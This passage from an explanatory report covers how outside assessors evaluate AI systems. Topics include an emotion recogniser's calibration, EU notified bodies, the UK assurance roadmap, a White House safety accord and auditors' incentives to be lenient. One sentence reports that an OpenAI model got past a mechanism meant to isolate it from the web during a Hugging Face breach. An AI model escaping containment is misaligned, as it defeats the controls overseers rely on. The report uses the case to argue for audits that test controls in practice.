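
where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to emotion $i$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and reaches its maximum, $\ln 4\approx 1.39$, when all four emotions are equally likely. The original model's entropy was 1.38.

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the model was not dependable. Its low confidence may not show this, because the original training method rewarded the model for the relative sizes of its four scores and ignored their overall size. A model trained this way can pick the right emotion with scores so small that the resulting probabilities are almost equal.

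To improve the model, they replaced a network of about 1,700 parameters with one of more than 300,000. They added a third collection of photographs, gave rarer emotions more weight, and trained the model on copies of the photographs altered to imitate bad light, blur and head coverings. They also labelled the images by gender, race and age.

| Measure | Original model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
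| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy, female and male faces | no result | 69.78% and 66.22% |
| Accuracy, White, Asian and Black faces | no result | nearly 70%, 67% and 62% |
| Accuracy, people aged 70 and over | no result | 45.61% |

The two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so part of the 14-point gain could be due to easier photographs. Running both models on the same test set would show how much. The new model also appears overconfident, since its average confidence is 79% but it is right only 68% of the time. The catalogue lists unrealistic estimates of uncertainty as a reliability risk, but Autischer and colleagues treat the higher confidence simply as an improvement.

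Without group results for the original model, the developers could not show that the new one was fairer. They left the low accuracy for people over 70 as it was, because they found no other suitable photographs and older people are not the installation's main audience. They acknowledge that this problem would have to be solved before the model was put to other uses. Even so, they conclude that the gaps are acceptable in every category they tested and that the model meets the catalogue's requirements for both dimensions. Its accuracy exceeded the 60% minimum, but the developers chose that minimum themselves because the catalogue does not set one.

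### Records and measurements

An assessor needs records and interviews to establish facts that tests cannot. The document tagger's intended users had never asked for it, which an accuracy test could not have shown. The loan model's outputs cannot show whether the supplier obtained its training data lawfully, who approved the last change or whether anyone is responsible for monitoring. Records also help assessors interpret measurements. An accuracy of 68%, for instance, means little if some of the test images were also in the training data.

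But a record of a control doesn't show that the control works. Suppose the bank has a written procedure for raising an alert when a group's monthly approval rate falls by 10 points, and minutes showing that the person named in it checks the figures every month. If the underlying rate falls by exactly 10 points, the alert will go off only about half the time, because chance moves the monthly figure up as often as down. A tester could discover this by feeding altered applications into the monitoring system, but not by reading the procedure.

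The Fraunhofer catalogue allows a favourable result before a system goes into operation, based on processes the company has only planned. Poretschkin and colleagues say an assessment during operation should also check whether those processes exist and work. Amsterdam's welfare model shows why this second check matters, because several reviewers approved the project before the live pilot revealed a bias in the opposite direction.

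### What a buyer can conclude

If the loan model received a 4 under the Carnegie Mellon procedure, the bank could conclude that an assessor had seen evidence on every topic and found nothing below intermediate. It could not conclude that the model makes few errors on the bank's own applicants. The model might even be unlawful, because a system can earn an intermediate grade for regulatory compliance by meeting "most" of the relevant standards.

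If a system has a favourable result under the Fraunhofer catalogue, the bank should ask which dimensions the assessor covered, who chose the pass marks and who ran the tests. The catalogue gives automated lending as an example of a use where fairness needs a high level of protection, so the margins that Autischer and colleagues accepted for an art installation would be a poor guide for lending. Poretschkin and colleagues consider an assessment more reliable if the assessor runs independent tests instead of relying on the developer's. Autischer and colleagues stress that a favourable result doesn't establish compliance with the EU AI Act.

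Some findings depend much more on the assessor than others. Autischer and colleagues published their code, so other researchers can check the accuracy figures, but each assessor has to judge whether a gap of almost eight points between racial groups is acceptable. In the Carnegie Mellon procedure, the difference between a basic and an intermediate grade can depend on whether there is "some" or "strong" reason to believe that a system beats current practice. The procedure's wording is also faulty in places. For four of the five stages, the top grade for using stakeholders' input literally describes a team that has not incorporated all of it.

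Three of the six experts warned that assessors could make errors in applying the procedure, among other reasons because their judgements might differ. Neither trial measured how consistently assessors judged. Two of the Carnegie Mellon researchers separately sorted three interview transcripts into themes and found substantial agreement, but that doesn't show whether they would have given a system the same grades.

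To find out, two assessors would need to grade the same system independently. The share of identical grades would not be enough, because some agreement happens by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of identical grades and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose both assessors grade 80% of items intermediate and 20% basic. They would agree on 68% of items by chance, so if they actually agreed on 75%, kappa would be only 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

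Even small disagreements could change the overall rating, because the lowest grade determines it. Suppose a system deserves at least an intermediate grade on all 82 items, but an assessor has a 2% chance of wrongly marking each one down to basic. If these errors are independent, the system has only a 19% chance of receiving the top rating it deserves.

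## Who accredits and pays the assessors: the EU, the UK and the United States

If a system's rating depends on the assessor's judgement, it matters who picked the assessor and who pays. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States have made different arrangements:

| | EU (AI Act) | UK | US (accord of September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an outside assessor | Makers of some biometric systems and of AI in some regulated products | No general requirement | Six companies that volunteered |
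| Who chooses and pays | The maker | The client | The developer |
| Who vouches for the assessor | An accreditation body and a national authority | Professional standards, still in preparation | Nobody |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including credit scoring, hiring, decisions on welfare benefits and several uses of biometrics. Before selling a system for one of these uses, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those for data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

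For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own systems. The provider checks its quality management and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. The loan model falls under this rule, so a bank could buy it with every required document even though no outsider had tested it. The Act also lets providers of hiring software assess their own systems, whereas New York City requires an independent auditor.

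The rules are stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions. A provider may assess such a system itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, or the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for this work, must assess the system. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public regulator takes the notified body's place. AI in products such as medical devices follows the rules for the product, which often require a notified body as well.

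The Austrian team's emotion recogniser would therefore probably need an outside assessor if its developers sold it before the standards were ready. CEN and CENELEC, the bodies writing the standards, missed their original deadline of April 2025. That October they released a draft on quality management for public comment and set a target of finishing the main standards by the end of 2026. A provider gets the legal benefit of a standard only after the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

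The delay was a main reason for postponing the law's high-risk rules. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that summer moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### What a notified body may inspect

A notified body starts with the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if necessary. It can demand more evidence or tests, and it must run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's.

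A notified body can get access to the trained model and its parameters only after it shows that it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking the system and makes a reasoned request. This order protects trade secrets but is poorly suited to robustness testing. An assessor who tries only black-box attacks may find nothing and so have no obvious grounds for requesting the parameters, even though a white-box attack might have succeeded.

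BSI is one of the first organisations to prepare for this role. On 24 March 2026 it obtained temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation council, the Raad voor Accreditatie, to assess high-risk biometric systems. The accreditation covers remote identification, emotion recognition and tools that group people by physical or behavioural traits. BSI becomes a notified body only once a member state also notifies the Commission. BSI's announcement gives no end date for the accreditation and no reason why it is temporary.

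BSI obtained it before the harmonised standards were ready. Without those standards, an assessor has to interpret the Act's own wording, such as the requirement that training data be "sufficiently representative". Two competent bodies could interpret that requirement more or less strictly, and a provider may choose any notified body.

The Act forbids notified bodies from helping to design the systems they assess or offering consultancy that would compromise their independence. In the same announcement, BSI recommends that companies use its algorithm and dataset testing service to reduce risk early, and it had already sold Corsight such a test. Testing isn't consultancy, but a firm that sells a client both early tests and the later compulsory assessment has more income to lose by disappointing that client.

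### Changes and monitoring after the sale

A certificate for one of the listed uses lasts at most four years, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

If the loan model's supplier retrains it every quarter, the new versions need no new assessment as long as the original documents describe the retraining and its expected effect on performance. If the supplier adds customers' phone records without having planned to, and this affects accuracy or bias, the model needs a new assessment. A bank that used the model to price life insurance would change the model's purpose and take on the legal duties of a provider.

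Because of the exception for planned changes, a plan that specifies only "quarterly retraining" would let each group's error rates drift a long way without a new assessment. A more useful plan would set limits, such as a maximum fall in any group's approval rate among people who repay, and commit the supplier to a new assessment if a version exceeds them.

After the sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The bank must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. The provider normally has 15 days to tell the authorities about one, or ten if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can count. But discrimination may become visible only when somebody compares thousands of decisions, and a refused applicant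 sees only one. The reporting duty therefore works only if the bank or provider regularly makes that comparison.

### The UK's plan for a profession

The British government treats outside assessment mainly as a market it wants to grow. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies selling AI assurance in the UK, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It projected that this contribution would exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. Independent firms made up a fairly small part of the market.

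The government considered certifying assessment methods and accrediting assessment firms, but judged it too early for either. A certifier needs a stable technical standard to judge a method against, and the methods for AI were still changing. The roadmap therefore starts with individual assessors, proposing a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework that could later become the basis for certifying or registering them.

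There is a good case for this order. The Sichuan standard set precise thresholds before anyone had settled how to measure, so an assessor who copies its example figures can't fail any model. But a code of ethics won't help a bank choose between two testing firms this year, and an honest assessor can still run a weak attack.

On 9 June 2026 the UK government launched an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing (*UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, Computer Weekly, 2026). Under the roadmap, such a group was to develop the code and the skills framework.

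The National Physical Laboratory, which tested face recognition for the police, does part of the technical work. Its new Centre for AI Measurement is part of the government's AI Assurance Innovation Fund. In September 2026 the centre asked developers, buyers, assessors and regulators what they could not yet test and where public support would help. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) explains that the answers will help decide which testing problems the centre takes up first. The centre concentrates on methods, measures and test facilities, which the government lacked when it put off certification. The centre's results could therefore eventually make certification practical.

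### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The two-page text, quoted at length in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control:

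1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

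The company decides what counts as operating as intended, so if it designed a filter to stop half of all dangerous requests and the filter does so, the auditor could report that it operates as intended. The text lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into other systems as areas to monitor, but not privacy or fairness. A company could therefore apparently comply without anyone testing for leaked personal data or unequal error rates.

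The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves other governance questions unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

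According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed in early December to hire external auditors by 31 December. They have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before there is a standard to audit against, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

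Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that many of the controls existed before the accord. They did not always work. In the breach of the AI company Hugging Face, an OpenAI model got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. An auditor who only confirmed that the mechanism existed would have missed the fault.

The accord also doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) calls this a critical gap in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business from stricter requirements, but the accord's text supports the criticism. Under the accord, a firm could help design a company's controls, agree to examine only some of them and then issue a favourable report.

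Congress could set such rules. A June discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), includes a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. But by the time of the accord, Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation.

### When the client can leave

An assessor who depends on clients for income has a reason to be lenient. Suppose that future work for a client is worth $V$ to the assessor, and that the chance of losing the client is $q_b$ after a bad report and $q_g$ after a good one. If the assessor overlooks a fault, there is a chance $d$ that somebody later discovers the fault and traces it back, at a cost to the assessor of $L$. Leniency then pays if

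$$(q_b-q_g)\,V>d\,L$$

Suppose a client's future work is worth £2 million to an assessor, who has a 50% chance of losing the client after a bad report and a 10% chance after a good one. Leniency is then worth £800,000 to the assessor on average. If there is a 5% chance that the leniency is discovered, discovery would need to cost the assessor more than £16 million to remove the temptation.

Most assessors presumably don't make this calculation. But clients can leave strict firms for lenient ones, so the market can shift towards lenient assessments even if nobody lies.

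A company can also benefit from honest disagreement. Imagine a borderline system that each honest assessor would pass with a probability of 30%. If the company hires four of them, their judgements are independent and it publishes only the best result, its chance of having a pass to publish is

$$1-0.7^4\approx 76\%$$

### Changing who assigns and pays

The most direct remedy is to stop the company from choosing its own auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, set minimum standards for them and assign them to developers. Developers who opt in would pay fees to fund the system. If the clearinghouse also paid the auditors, a bad report would no longer put their future income at risk, so $q_b$ and $q_g$ would be equal and the gain from leniency would disappear.

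Good experimental evidence for this idea comes from outside AI. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had some readings checked again. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their emissions.

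The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much assigning auditors would achieve by itself. Measuring chimney smoke is also easier to repeat than deciding whether a loan model is fair enough. Without a reliable second measurement, a clearinghouse would find it harder to catch a careless auditor.

The Federation's comparisons with other industries are less persuasive. It argues that nobody would rely on carmakers' own safety assessments, but American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and independent crash tests supplement this. It also points out that a board under government oversight accredits the firms that audit public companies, but those companies still choose and pay their auditors. One of the main American crash-testing organisations is a useful example. Car insurers fund it, and they want accurate results because they pay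 for accidents. Banks that buy loan models could pool money for tests in the same way.

Its statement that AI safety claims rest "entirely" on tests by companies or their chosen vendors is also too strong. NIST tests face recognition free of charge, and the Michigan researchers needed no permission from Epic to publish their results on the sepsis alarm. But assessments of the largest AI developers do mostly depend on the developers' cooperation.

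A developer that expects a bad result can stay out of an opt-in scheme, as it can with Singapore's and CAICT's voluntary programmes. Congress could make the fee compulsory, or large customers could refuse to buy unassessed systems.

### Accreditation, access, publication and liability

Accreditation increases $L$, since a firm that loses it can lose all its clients, not just one. Singapore has begun to accredit AI testers. Accreditors can also come under pressure. By November 2026, staff at the US Commerce Department's centre for AI standards were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so it wants private auditors to do the technical work.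 The clearinghouse it proposes would still be federal and would need protection from the same political influence.

Rights of access to data, models and staff let assessors find faults that the company would prefer to leave out of scope. Publication increases $d$, because other people can look for what the assessor missed. The rules would need to make a company register each assessment before the work begins, so that it can't publish only the best of four results. Desai wants reports to state their scope, limits and material findings, which would also help a buyer notice if nobody had tested for leakage.

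Liability makes a careless report more expensive for the assessor. The EU requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, unless the state assumes the liability or does the assessment itself. But an assessor who fears lawsuits may write an opinion too narrow to be of much use. Some American proposals would give certified developers a legal defence if their systems later cause harm. This would encourage developers to volunteer for assessment, but if the assessor is lenient, injured people could end up worse off than with no assessment.

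*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. It could also miss the main causes of risk or neglect the harms that affect people most. The paper's example is New York City's hiring law, which appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. A clearinghouse that assigned fully independent auditors could have the same problem if the rules required them to measure only selection rates.

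*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology's survey of American plans, says that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. It also says that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to. None of the payment schemes solves that problem.

### Cost, secrecy, scarce experts and early standards

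Desai warns that expensive assessments could exclude small developers. A £60,000 assessment adds 60p to each loan for a lender that makes 100,000 loans a year, but £60 for one that makes 1,000. Fees could rise with revenue, and testing could be more thorough where the possible harm is greater. The AI Act already requires notified bodies to reduce their fees for smaller companies. Because even a very small lender's model can discriminate, low revenue is a reason to subsidise the test rather than skip it.

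Developers also worry about trade secrets. Assessors can work on the developer's premises or through a secure connection, under a duty of confidentiality, and publish error rates but not parameters. These measures address most of the concern, but an assessor with competing clients could still carry knowledge from one to another.

Scarce expertise is harder to deal with. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand model behaviour and attacks, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither group can necessarily assess a whole system. Joint teams help. For example, a service from the American accountants' institute and the start-up AIUC combines an examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. But many people who can attack advanced models have probably worked for a company that builds them. A strict ban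 on past ties would leave too few assessors, so for some years disclosure and a waiting period may be the best available rule.

The objection that standards are premature is stronger against fixed pass marks than against disclosure rules. Regulators could already require assessors to state in every report the version tested, the attacks tried, the sample size for each group, the margin of error and who paid for the assessment. Assessors can supply these facts before there is agreement on how small a gap between groups must be to pass.
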